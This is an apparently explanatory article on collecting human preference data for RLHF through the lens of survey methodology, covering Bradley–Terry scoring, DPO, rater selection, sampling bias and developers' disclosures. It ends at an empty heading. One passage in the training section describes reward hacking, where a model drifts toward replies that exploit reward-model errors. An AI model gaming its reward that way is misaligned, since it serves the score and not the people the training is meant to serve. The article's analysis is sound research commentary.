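# Survey methods in collecting human feedback for language models

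## How human preference data is collected and why it resembles a survey

Human preference data records people's judgments about which outputs of a language model are better. Researchers call these people annotators, labellers or raters. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have relied on this data because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. The standard way to improve a model using these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices, so that it gives higher scores to the responses it predicts people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

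Like pollsters, people who collect preference judgments ask a sample of people a question and treat the answers as a guide to what a much larger group wants. Social scientists have spent decades studying how polls and surveys go wrong, in a field called survey methodology. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue in *Position* (2024) that AI developers should borrow from it. How far the comparison holds depends on how raters choose an answer and what developers do with those choices.

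### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

In the first phase of training, a language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator that reflects the biases of that text. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second phase, post-training. They usually begin by having people write exemplary answers to sample prompts and training the model to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give reasons for not stopping there: good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to write. People can compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one.

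The running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many different language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions can change and it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's reply.

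The candidate set is the group of replies a rater chooses from. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that raters usually chose between two outputs, though some projects showed four and one showed as many as nine. Most gave raters no way to reject all the outputs. PRISM compares replies from different developers' models, but a company training its own model normally wants both replies to come from that model or a close relative. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls such data "on-policy" and explains that it is preferred because models differ in their habits of phrasing, so judgments about one family carry over imperfectly to another.

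After the participant chooses a reply, the record holds the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one. Many interfaces also have participants rate how much better the preferred reply is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training. The preference is only relative to the other reply, and both can be wrong. If the other model had answered only "Cyril Ramaphosa", the participant might well have rejected GPT-4's longer version of the same fact.

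Companies buy these records in bulk. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. He estimates that a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

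The developer now trains the reward model, which is often a copy of a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until preferred replies tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The reward model is useful because it can then score replies that no person has read, so a few hundred thousand human choices can guide training on many more replies than people could judge.

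In the last stage the language model writes replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer does not simply maximise the score. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, r(x, y) for the reward, π for the model in training and π_ref for the model as it stood before this stage. The usual objective is then

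average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and τ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards replies that exploit mistakes in the reward model, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the mistakes, some of which originate with the raters.

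### From choices to scores

The link between a choice and a score is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 50%. Suppose 64% of raters prefer A. Solving for the difference gives

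r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.64 / 0.36) = ln(1.78) ≈ 0.58

Rewards of 0.58 and 0 would fit this result, and so would 10.58 and 10. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a high score does not show whether a reply is good in absolute terms.

The developer fits the reward function by maximising the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This does not require many votes on each pair, because a choice about one reply also affects the scores of replies with similar features.

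A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For a model that is optimal under the penalised objective above, the reward must satisfy

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of rewards and train the language model directly on the choices. This makes training much simpler, but it still relies on the same clicks, with whatever errors they contain.

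In its standard form, the formula also assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. A 64% result could mean that every rater picks A about 64% of the time, or that 64 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and 36 firmly prefer B. The estimated difference is 0.58 in both cases, although a company might want to respond differently to a divided public than to an indifferent one.

### Two ways for the score to be wrong

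Survey methodologists distinguish two kinds of error. Measurement errors occur when the recorded answer doesn't capture the person's judgment. Representation errors occur when the people who answered don't represent the target population, the group whose judgments the data should describe. A survey can avoid one kind and still have the other, as in Eckman and colleagues' example of a health insurance survey whose organisers hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. Even if every respondent answers truthfully, the survey will overestimate coverage because people with insurance are more likely to be in those rooms.

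Either kind of error can produce the same 64%. To illustrate measurement error first, with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of attentive raters would choose A, but 30% of all raters click at random. The developer then observes 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%, and estimates a reward difference of 0.58 when the attentive raters' choices imply 0.85.

Suppose instead that everyone pays attention, and that the target population is half younger and half older people. A is preferred by 70% of the younger half and 30% of the older half, so the population is evenly split and the reward model should score A and B equally. If 85% of the raters are young, the developer observes 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 64% preferring A, and the reward model learns a preference that the population does not have.

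Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would not help with either problem. It would only make the 64% estimate more precise. The two problems also need different remedies, because better attention checks would not correct the age imbalance, and raters in a perfectly balanced sample can still click at random.

An unrepresentative pool causes selection bias only when people's likelihood of taking part is correlated with their likelihood of giving a particular answer. If younger and older people chose A equally often, the 85% would not matter. Eckman and colleagues imagine a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who may be more willing to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations and also quicker to see a violation in them. The researchers expect some correlation of this sort in many labelling tasks, and think RLHF is especially exposed because its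 labels are opinions.

### How a rater arrives at an answer

The standard account of how people answer questions comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his co-authors. Eckman and colleagues summarise it as four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. The South African example shows what a rater must do at each step.

Comprehension means understanding the question and the answer options. A rater who reads a prompt, two replies and an instruction such as "choose the better response" has to decide what "better" means. One rater might take it to mean more accurate, and another more pleasant to read. Survey researchers use the term "construct" for the quality a question is meant to measure. These two raters are judging different constructs, but the recorded choices don't show which one each rater used.

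Next the rater searches memory for relevant information (retrieval). A person who last followed South African politics in 2017 will remember Zuma as president and may mark down the correct reply. A rater who knows nothing about the topic must either look the answer up or go by how confident each reply sounds.

Integration is the step in which annotators weigh the qualities of each reply. GPT-4's reply gives the right name and adds two clauses of hedging, which some readers find responsible and others tiresome. Weighing is quick when the other reply is plainly wrong, but it takes most of the annotator's effort when both replies are correct and differ only in length, detail and manner.

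Finally, the rater matches their judgment to one of the options on the screen. A rater who thinks both replies are poor may have no option to express that. Raters may also return to an earlier step, as when someone notices a "tie" option late and reconsiders how large a difference has to be before it counts.

Opinion questions are especially hard to answer this way because people often have no settled opinion to retrieve, so they form one on the spot. Their answers can then depend on wording, order and layout, and some may reflect no real preference.

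Going through all four steps properly is tiring, and many people take shortcuts. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick calls this satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one. Eckman and colleagues collect evidence of these shortcuts from surveys. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents do not read every option in a select-all-that-apply list. Respondents also tend to skip instructions and seldom click on definitions, especially when they think they already know what a term means. Shortcuts become more common as a questionnaire gets longer.

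Raters could cut each step short in a rating task. They might skip the guidelines and judge by their own idea of quality, trust whichever reply sounds right instead of checking a claim, or choose based on the first difference they see, perhaps length or neat formatting. At the extreme, they might click the left-hand reply every time, which survey researchers call straightlining when it happens in a grid of questions. Pay and interface design can add other incentives. Survey respondents learn to answer "no" when a "yes" brings up follow-up questions, and raters have the same reason to leave a "harmful" box empty if ticking it opens a long form.

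There is less direct evidence about raters than about survey respondents. Lambert reports that preference data has a prefix bias, in which the opening of a reply disproportionately influences the choice, and a bias towards verbose replies. Both biases would be expected if raters skim, but they don't prove that raters do, since some careful readers may like long answers.

The effect on training depends on which shortcut raters take. Random clicking pulls every comparison towards 50%, which makes the estimated differences too small but still leaves the better reply ahead. A shortcut that many raters share is worse. If they all choose the longer reply, the reward model learns to score longer replies higher, and the last stage of RLHF then trains the language model to be long-winded.

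### How far the comparison with surveys holds

Eckman and colleagues begin by noting that a labelling task looks like a web survey, with a prompt, a question and a closed set of answers. As in a survey, the question can be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which of these responses is most helpful?). If labellers and survey respondents are similar people doing similar tasks, they should make the same kinds of errors. Such errors did appear in one experiment on offensive tweets, where splitting a question across two screens changed both the labels and the performance of the models trained on them.

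Unlike a survey, which asks many different questions and ends after the last one, a labelling task repeats nearly the same question and often continues until the labeller chooses to quit. This probably makes measurement worse, because labellers take more shortcuts the longer they work.

Surveys mostly ask people about their own habits and opinions, whereas labellers usually judge something outside themselves, such as an image or a product review. This difference holds when labellers identify cats or bicycles in images, where their backgrounds may matter little. It is much weaker for preference data, because the answer to "Which response is most helpful?" depends on what the rater finds helpful.

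The most serious difference is that a pollster wants to estimate a proportion in a population, while a developer wants a model that predicts labels for cases nobody has labelled. The developer has no interest in what share of the public would call a particular reply rude. Eckman and colleagues therefore accept that the labels on any single item need not mirror the population, but they maintain that the population's views should still be represented across all the items. This seems right, because a reward model that predicts its raters perfectly has learned their judgments, including any that the public does not share. The usual check is to test the reward model on comparisons held back from training, but this cannot reveal the problem when the same pool of raters supplied those comparisons.

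So the two needs they identify, accurate answers and a suitable range of people, still apply despite the differences. Much of the detail remains conjecture because the labelling studies they cite mostly concern hate speech, images and similar material, with little on chatbot replies. On some points, such as the reading level of instructions, they knew of no research.

The conjectures are hard to test because published work often omits the necessary details. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figures for how often raters agreed. American polling firms that join their professional association's Transparency Initiative agree to disclose question wording, recruitment and weighting, but AI developers have no equivalent practice. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released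 with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### How much human judgment remains in 2026

Human choices are no longer the only training signal. A language model can compare responses instead of a person, which is called AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, people write a set of principles and a model applies them. Automatic checks can also replace raters. For example, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g.

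*Who's in Charge?* (2026) says post-training now goes well beyond human feedback alone and often includes synthetic data (text that models generate), but it still gives human feedback "a central role". No public source gives the human share of preference data, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

The companies' own disclosures confirm that they use human judgment but give little detail. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires, lists "human-preference data" among the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family but gives no amounts. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, reports in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that it used reinforcement learning on both human and synthetic reward signals.

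Anthropic is vaguer about Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions preference data for reinforcement learning but leaves open whether people or models expressed the preferences. Anthropic also says it may train on chats where a user pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It was more specific about the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8. A passage of that model's system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a database of technology companies' policies, describes workers on data platforms helping through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data, users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and material that vendors and experienced professionals create. It does not mention preference data, but the document is so general that this is weak evidence of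 whether OpenAI used any.

People still contribute to training in several ways besides paid comparisons. They write the principles that AI judges apply, produce demonstrations of professional work, and press feedback buttons. Lambert also lists writing prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and difficult tasks at the edge of what models can do. Automatic checks have taken over questions with a verifiable answer, but there is no such check for whether a reply is kind, balanced or too long, and survey error is hardest to avoid on these questions.

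Giving those questions to an AI judge does not remove the error. Eckman and colleagues point to studies in which language models, having learned from human data, showed many of the response biases familiar from surveys. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalizes the arrangement as a small number n of human labels alongside a larger number N of cheap AI labels. It defines bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring a reply and the human probability. This definition treats the human labels as the standard, so if the n raters misread the question or came from too narrow a pool, an AI judge could match their labels perfectly, show no bias, and repeat their error N times.

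## Deciding whose judgment is wanted and recruiting the raters

Before recruiting raters, a developer has to decide what kind of judgment it wants from them. Pollsters can usually skip this step because polls ask people for their own opinions. Preference data is more ambiguous. The person who preferred GPT-4's reply about the South African president may have been supplying a fact about South Africa, expressing a taste for cautious answers, or guessing what the model's developer would want. A developer who wants facts needs different raters from one who wants tastes, and neither group may be good at applying a company's policy.

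### What a rater's answer stands for

Raters can play three roles, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, hired raters stand in for the system's designers, who know roughly what they want but cannot read fifty thousand replies themselves. A designer can overrule a rater's choice, because the choice is meant only to reproduce the designer's view. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI project that preceded ChatGPT. Its researchers said that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the guidelines, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

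When raters provide evidence, they know something the designers don't, so the designers would be irrational to ignore them. Raters may know whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine, or whether most users would find a reply offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because its researchers let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Evidence can be hard to distinguish from extension. Coyne also counts a 2022 DeepMind project as evidence because raters judged whether replies broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". But DeepMind chose those rules, so one could as easily say that the raters were extending its policy.

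If the raters instead have authority, their choice gives the company a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not the choice is correct, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it a mistake. No single contractor has this authority, but Coyne thinks a group of raters can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company agrees to accept their decisions. One objection is that the company writes the questions, pays the raters and can throw the data away. Coyne answers that governments create independent agencies that can overrule them, and that a company could likewise choose not to interfere once the process has begun. That is possible in principle, though Coyne concedes that companies seldom explicitly agree to accept raters' decisions.

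The table sets out what Coyne recommends for each role.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to check their answers | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who predict the designers' choices well | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among raters | Majority, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | Usually majority |
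| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views unusually well | Neither method suits, since people in a community disagree | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither method suits | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

When raters judge facts, their number matters as well as their knowledge. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem explains why. If raters judge a claim independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of 25 about 85%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 is right only about 15% of the time. A developer unsure about a medical dosage should therefore pay for a few pharmacists instead of hiring more amateurs. The theorem also requires the raters to be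 independent, since 25 raters who all consult the same web page provide little more evidence than one.

A pool of raters judging harm needs people from many groups, but their numbers need not match their shares of the population. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position often know things that outsiders don't, including how a decision will hurt them. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years may notice a problem with a reply about accessible travel that a hundred other raters would miss. A proportionate sample of 100 might contain only one or two people from a small group, which may not be enough to catch the problem.

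A single reply can call for all three roles. Whether Cyril Ramaphosa is president is a matter of fact. Whether to add that political positions can change is mostly a matter of style, and Coyne would let the company decide because it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Reasonable people disagree about whether Jacob Zuma was a good president, and if the user had asked that, Coyne thinks the company should seek binding input from the public on whether the model should take a side. The paper therefore recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities, each with its own raters and instructions.

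In practice, the developer still sorts the questions by whose judgment they call for, so it keeps a good deal of power even when it hands over the judgments. Coyne considers whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne classes the question as one of authority because refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A developer who treated it as purely factual would recruit people who knew the answer, a very different pool of raters.

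Many projects also mix the roles by accident. If a company asks raters about community standards and then dismisses those who disagree with its staff, it undermines its own survey. Coyne calls this self-defeat and finds mild cases of it in both early projects. Anthropic's researchers let raters decide what "harmless" meant but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' judgment into the raters', perhaps unavoidably. OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to reproduce the researchers' preferences, yet asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which tests independent knowledge.

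### When representativeness is beside the point

Coyne argues that if raters are only extending the designers' judgment, the common criticism of RLHF that raters do not resemble the public is "misplaced". A tax office, similarly, needs its clerks to apply the code correctly, not to hold a representative range of opinions about tax. Coyne even expects a good pool of this kind to lean towards people who are demographically similar to the designers, since they are more likely to guess what the designers would say.

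A rater's age and politics should not matter when the policy settles the case. For example, if the guidelines tell raters to reject any reply that gives a home address, recruiting a cross-section of the public to apply that rule would waste money.

Many guidelines leave far more to the rater's judgment. OpenAI's overall instruction to its raters was to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, personal judgment or community standards, and suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters often agree so little. Where a policy gives no answer, raters use their own sense of what is good, so their backgrounds matter again. A developer could find out how often this happens by giving the same comparisons to two groups of trained raters from different backgrounds. If both groups make the same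 choices, the mix of raters doesn't matter for those comparisons.

A policy can also depend on the public's views, as when a designer wants the model to avoid whatever its users find offensive. Coyne calls this a nested preference and accepts that raters should then reflect the users' views rather than the designer's. A developer relying on extension can therefore skip representative sampling only if it wants the model to learn the designers' own views.

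Even when a policy is complete, it matters who wrote it. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles and a model applies them to responses, so the developer needs a representative sample only for choosing the principles. Chalkidis (2025) surveyed developers' public documents in *Decoding Alignment* and thinks that the principle on respect for disability rights in Claude 3's constitution most likely came from such an exercise with members of the public.

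### From a target population to a pool of raters

When the public's views do matter, the developer has to say which public is its target population. For a chatbot, it could be current users, everyone the chatbot affects, or the adults of a particular country. These groups can want different things. A school's pupils may like a chatbot that writes essays for them, while their teachers, who never use it, have to deal with the essays. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't specify whether "population" means the people who use the models or the people the models affect, and they leave the question to later work.

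The next step is to choose a sampling frame, the list or pool from which raters are drawn. A national survey might use a register of addresses, while developers more often use a data vendor's workforce. People in the target population who are missing from the frame cannot be selected, a gap survey researchers call undercoverage. For example, a vendor that recruits only online and in English cannot supply the views of people who are offline or speak no English, however carefully it chooses among its workers.

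People in the frame then decide whether to take part, and for how long. This self-selection happens twice in a vendor's workforce, first when people sign up with the vendor and again when they accept a particular job. Research cited by Eckman and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. Self-selection biases the data only on questions where the traits that lead people to take part also affect what they choose.

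### Calculating the bias

Suppose a population of 10,000 people is split into two groups of 5,000. In the first group, 70% prefer response X and 8% join the rater pool. In the second, 40% prefer X and 2% join. The pool then contains 400 people from the first group, of whom 280 prefer X, and 100 from the second, of whom 40 do. In total, 320 of the 500 raters, or 64%, prefer X, compared with 55% of the whole population.

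The pool's 64% support for X overstates the population's 55% by nine percentage points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these shares give reward differences of 0.58 and 0.20.

Survey statisticians have a general expression for this error. Let p be a person's probability of joining and let y equal 1 if the person prefers X and 0 otherwise. For a large pool, the share preferring X is the average of p·y across the population divided by the average of p. Subtracting the true share, the average of y, gives

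bias = [average(p·y) − average(p) · average(y)] / average(p) = Cov(p, y) / average(p)

Cov(p, y) is the covariance between joining and preferring X, which is positive when people who are more likely to join are also more likely to prefer X. In the example, the average of p·y is 320/10,000 = 0.032, the average joining rate is 0.05 and the true share is 0.55. The covariance is therefore 0.032 − 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0045. Dividing it by the average joining rate gives 0.0045/0.05 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

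This formula does not include the size of the pool. If a recruiting drive raised the joining rates tenfold, to 80% and 20%, the pool would have 5,000 members, but the result would still be 64%. More recruiting helps only if it targets the underrepresented group. Raising the second group's rate from 2% to 4% while leaving the first at 8% would lower the result to 60%.

The bias also depends on the question. On a different comparison, where 40% of the first group and 70% of the second preferred X, a survey of the same 500 people would give 46% instead of the true 55%. So a vendor cannot certify its raters as unbiased for every question, since a pool that works well for questions about grammar may do badly on jokes about religion.

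In an ordinary survey, a respondent answers each question once, but some paid raters stay for an hour and others for months. Most training methods count each comparison equally, so a person's influence depends on how many comparisons they complete. Suppose each rater in the first group completes 300 comparisons and each rater in the second completes 100. The first group then supplies twelve times as many judgments, and about 68% of the judgments in the data favor X. Researchers can account for this by replacing p in the formula with the number of comparisons each person is expected to contribute.

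Eckman and colleagues attribute the covariance to characteristics that influence both a labeller's decision to take the work and their labels, as with the keen cyclist. They cite evidence that characteristics affect labels in several kinds of task. In one study, conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language. In another, labellers in the United States were more likely than those in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image. These studies do not measure the bias in any chatbot's training data, because they do not cover preferences between chatbot replies and the joining rates are unknown. Many labelling projects also record nothing about their labellers, so they cannot detect the effect.

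Raters' backgrounds can affect both whether they take the work and how they answer, and a developer can address either effect. It can recruit people who would not normally do such work, or train its raters until their backgrounds make little difference to their answers. Training makes sense under extension, where raters apply the developer's own judgment. It would ruin a study of what the public prefers, because such a study needs to measure the differences between raters. Eckman and colleagues note that survey researchers have no interest in removing these differences for this reason. The developer can also weight the answers after collecting them.

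### Quotas, lotteries and random samples

The cheapest way to balance a pool is to set quotas. The recruiter decides in advance how many people of each age, sex or region to accept and admits volunteers until each category is full. Equal quotas for the two groups in the example would give the correct result, (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%.

The quota sample's estimate is correct only because, within each group, whether people joined was unrelated to which response they preferred. Suppose instead that the few volunteers from the second group are chatbot enthusiasts, 60% of whom prefer X, compared with 40% of the whole group. The unbalanced pool would then show 68% preferring X, and the quota sample would show 65%, which is ten points too high even though its demographics are right. Quotas also depend on people describing themselves truthfully, and Eckman and colleagues cite a report that some crowdworkers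 give false demographic details to protect their privacy.

In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a frame, and everyone in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. People cannot volunteer. If everyone chosen took part, self-selection would disappear, including on characteristics nobody thought to measure. But many people refuse. If only 8% of one group and 2% of the other accept, the pool again shows 64%. Survey organisations try to reduce refusals with repeated reminders, small gifts and appeals to public service, but find this increasingly difficult. Eckman and colleagues doubt that random recruitment would work for labelling, because many people have no interest in doing it. It might be more realistic for a short session of a few comparisons than for a job that lasts weeks, but a short session yields much less data per person.

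Organisers of citizens' assemblies combine quotas with a lottery, a method called sortition. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applied this to PRISM. It drew a panel by lottery so that its members met demographic quotas, then trained Meta's Llama models with DPO on the panel's choices alone. It evaluated the models against a 75-clause constitution from a representative US panel. Models trained on the lottery panel's choices ranked above models trained on everyone in PRISM. Models trained on all participants, with each weighted by their chance of being drawn, also ranked above those trained on the full dataset without weighting, but by a smaller margin.

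The weighted version was more competitive on another dataset, because drawing a panel there meant discarding many more good comparisons. The lottery could also draw only from people who had already joined PRISM, so although it could correct the panel's demographics, it left out people who had never volunteered for a study of chatbots.

### Who has done the rating

The most detailed public descriptions of raters date from 2022. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to Chalkidis, three-quarters were under 35, about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and there were almost as many women as men. Eckman and colleagues report that 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, while Chalkidis gives 17% for the United States and 53% for South-East Asia. These figures probably mix nationality with ethnicity,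 since Bangladesh is in South Asia and the numbers are hard to reconcile if they all describe where people lived.

The prompts came mostly from people using OpenAI's models through its online Playground, but a different, much smaller group of contractors decided which answers were better. If the target population was OpenAI's users, the sampling frame contained hardly any of them. OpenAI's researchers could defend this because they said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and had chosen raters who agreed with them. But the raters' own tastes could still affect the ratings wherever the guidelines were vague.

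Forty raters is a small sample, even if they are the right people. If 40 raters are chosen at random from a population in which 55% like cautious answers, and each rater's taste never changes, the share of the pool that likes cautious answers has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/40), or about eight percentage points. It is therefore quite possible for most of the pool to dislike caution. Asking each rater about a thousand more pairs would measure that rater's taste more precisely but add no information about the rest of the population.

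Anthropic's researchers recruited mainly US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "master" qualification, screened for the most prolific, and later added people from Upwork. Coyne reports that they selected for how sophisticated and varied a person's conversations with the model were. They did not filter by agreement with the research team. The raters in Chalkidis's summary were all based in the United States. About 68% were white, around 80% were 45 or younger, more than 70% had a degree, and 10% identified as LGBTQ+.

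Selecting raters for sophisticated conversation may have helped if the aim was the wisdom of a crowd. It probably hurt if the aim was to learn what Americans find helpful, since people who write sophisticated messages to a chatbot may also prefer sophisticated replies. Choosing prolific workers gives extra weight to people with the most time for online tasks.

Anthropic published about 160,000 of these comparisons, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as widely used. Meta used it to train the reward models for Llama 2, alongside about 1.4 million comparisons of its own. The preferences of a few American crowdworkers therefore helped shape a model from a company that had no part in recruiting them.

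Eckman and colleagues also cite research on the wider industry, which found that labellers tend to live in the Global South while the models they help train benefit educated people in the Global North. This is mainly a question of fair work when raters apply a detailed policy, but it is also a question of measurement when their own preferences become the training signal, because the developer is then asking people in one place what people in another would like.

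### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis searched public documents for answers to the same ten questions about six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One question was how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The documents run to August 2025, and the answers are less detailed for newer models.

Chalkidis found no further information about raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Meta described a multi-step test of Llama 2 annotators that covered reading, writing and sensitive topics, but gave no numbers or demographics. The test may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Later Llama documents did not cover annotator screening or demographics. Google said of the first Gemini models that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and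 evaluation initiatives", without saying whether these included collecting preferences. The documents for Gemma and Qwen did not describe the raters.

Anthropic continued to mention raters, but only in general terms. Its 2024 document for Claude 3 said that data work platforms hired and managed people who selected preferred outputs, evaluated outputs and tested the models adversarially. It made a similar statement for Claude 4 in 2025, and the 2026 passage about Claude Opus 4.8 lists the same three tasks. None of these descriptions includes how many workers there are, where they live or how they were chosen.

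Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models. Developers typically reach these workers through vendors, which struggle to organise enough people and give priority to customers with large budgets or influential brands. Work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding must be booked weeks ahead. The available raters may therefore differ from those a sampling plan would call for, and a small developer may have little choice.

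Slides from a short course by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) list crowdworkers, domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, researchers and graduate students, and language models as types of labeller. Experts are accurate but scarce and expensive, so companies use them for specialised tasks. The slides describe the company Prolific as offering "representative annotator pools", but readers can't interpret that description without knowing which population the pool represents and on which characteristics. Eckman and colleagues name Prolific among the platforms whose workers do not reflect the population of the United States or the world. Both statements can be true, because a platform can select a demographically balanced panel from an unbalanced membership.

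Companies also collect choices from their own users. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT, which sometimes offers two replies and asks which is better. This solves much of the coverage problem if the target population is the product's users. Self-selection remains a problem, since many users ignore such requests and those who answer may be unusually pleased, annoyed or conscientious. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on these choices or only uses them to compare models.

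Disclosure might also indicate quality. Eckman and colleagues cite an analysis in which American polling firms that had joined their profession's transparency scheme produced more accurate polls than firms that had not. This doesn't prove that disclosure makes polls better, because careful firms may be more willing to join. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues praised five AI projects for openness about labelling, including InstructGPT and Anthropic's early work. Three of the five date from 2022 and two from 2020.

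### Survey research and content moderation

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) also focus mainly on how raters are selected and instructed. They argue that RLHF is both survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform allows, because the result determines what a model will and will not produce. They examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards and built an interactive visualisation of how the company's stated reasons for its designs changed.

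D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current RLHF projects fall short of established survey standards. Developers do not properly define the population, and there are weaknesses in construct validity (whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure) and in how developers combine answers and interpret the results. The paper argues that developers tell raters beforehand what good behaviour is and then filter out or merge their disagreements, even though companies present RLHF as a way of learning contested and varied human preferences. These conclusions come from the paper's abstract, which does not include the evidence for them, but the criticism closely matches what Coyne and Chalkidis found in the early projects.

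A defender of OpenAI could reply that the company never presented InstructGPT as a poll, that its researchers said whose preferences they were using, and that a company applying its own policy has no duty to define a public. The content-moderation half of the argument still applies, because if raters are enforcing a policy, the important questions are what the policy contains, who wrote it and how outsiders can challenge it. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that these normative constraints lie deep inside the systems, which makes them hard to examine. The author of a post that a platform deletes can at least see that it is gone, but a chatbot user never sees the replies that training has made unlikely.

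To judge RLHF as a survey, an outsider would need to know the target population, where the raters came from, their characteristics and how many comparisons each completed. Judging it as moderation would require the guidelines, the worked examples and the rules for removing raters who disagreed. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that developers disclose too little for anyone to assess how well a deployed model serves people with different values. Coyne warns that a company that publishes only a flattering summary can credit a model's behaviour to independent experts or representatives of the public, even though its own staff wrote the policy and dismissed the raters who departed from it. Responsibility for any harm then appears to lie with people who never had the power to decide.

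## Choosing the responses that raters compare

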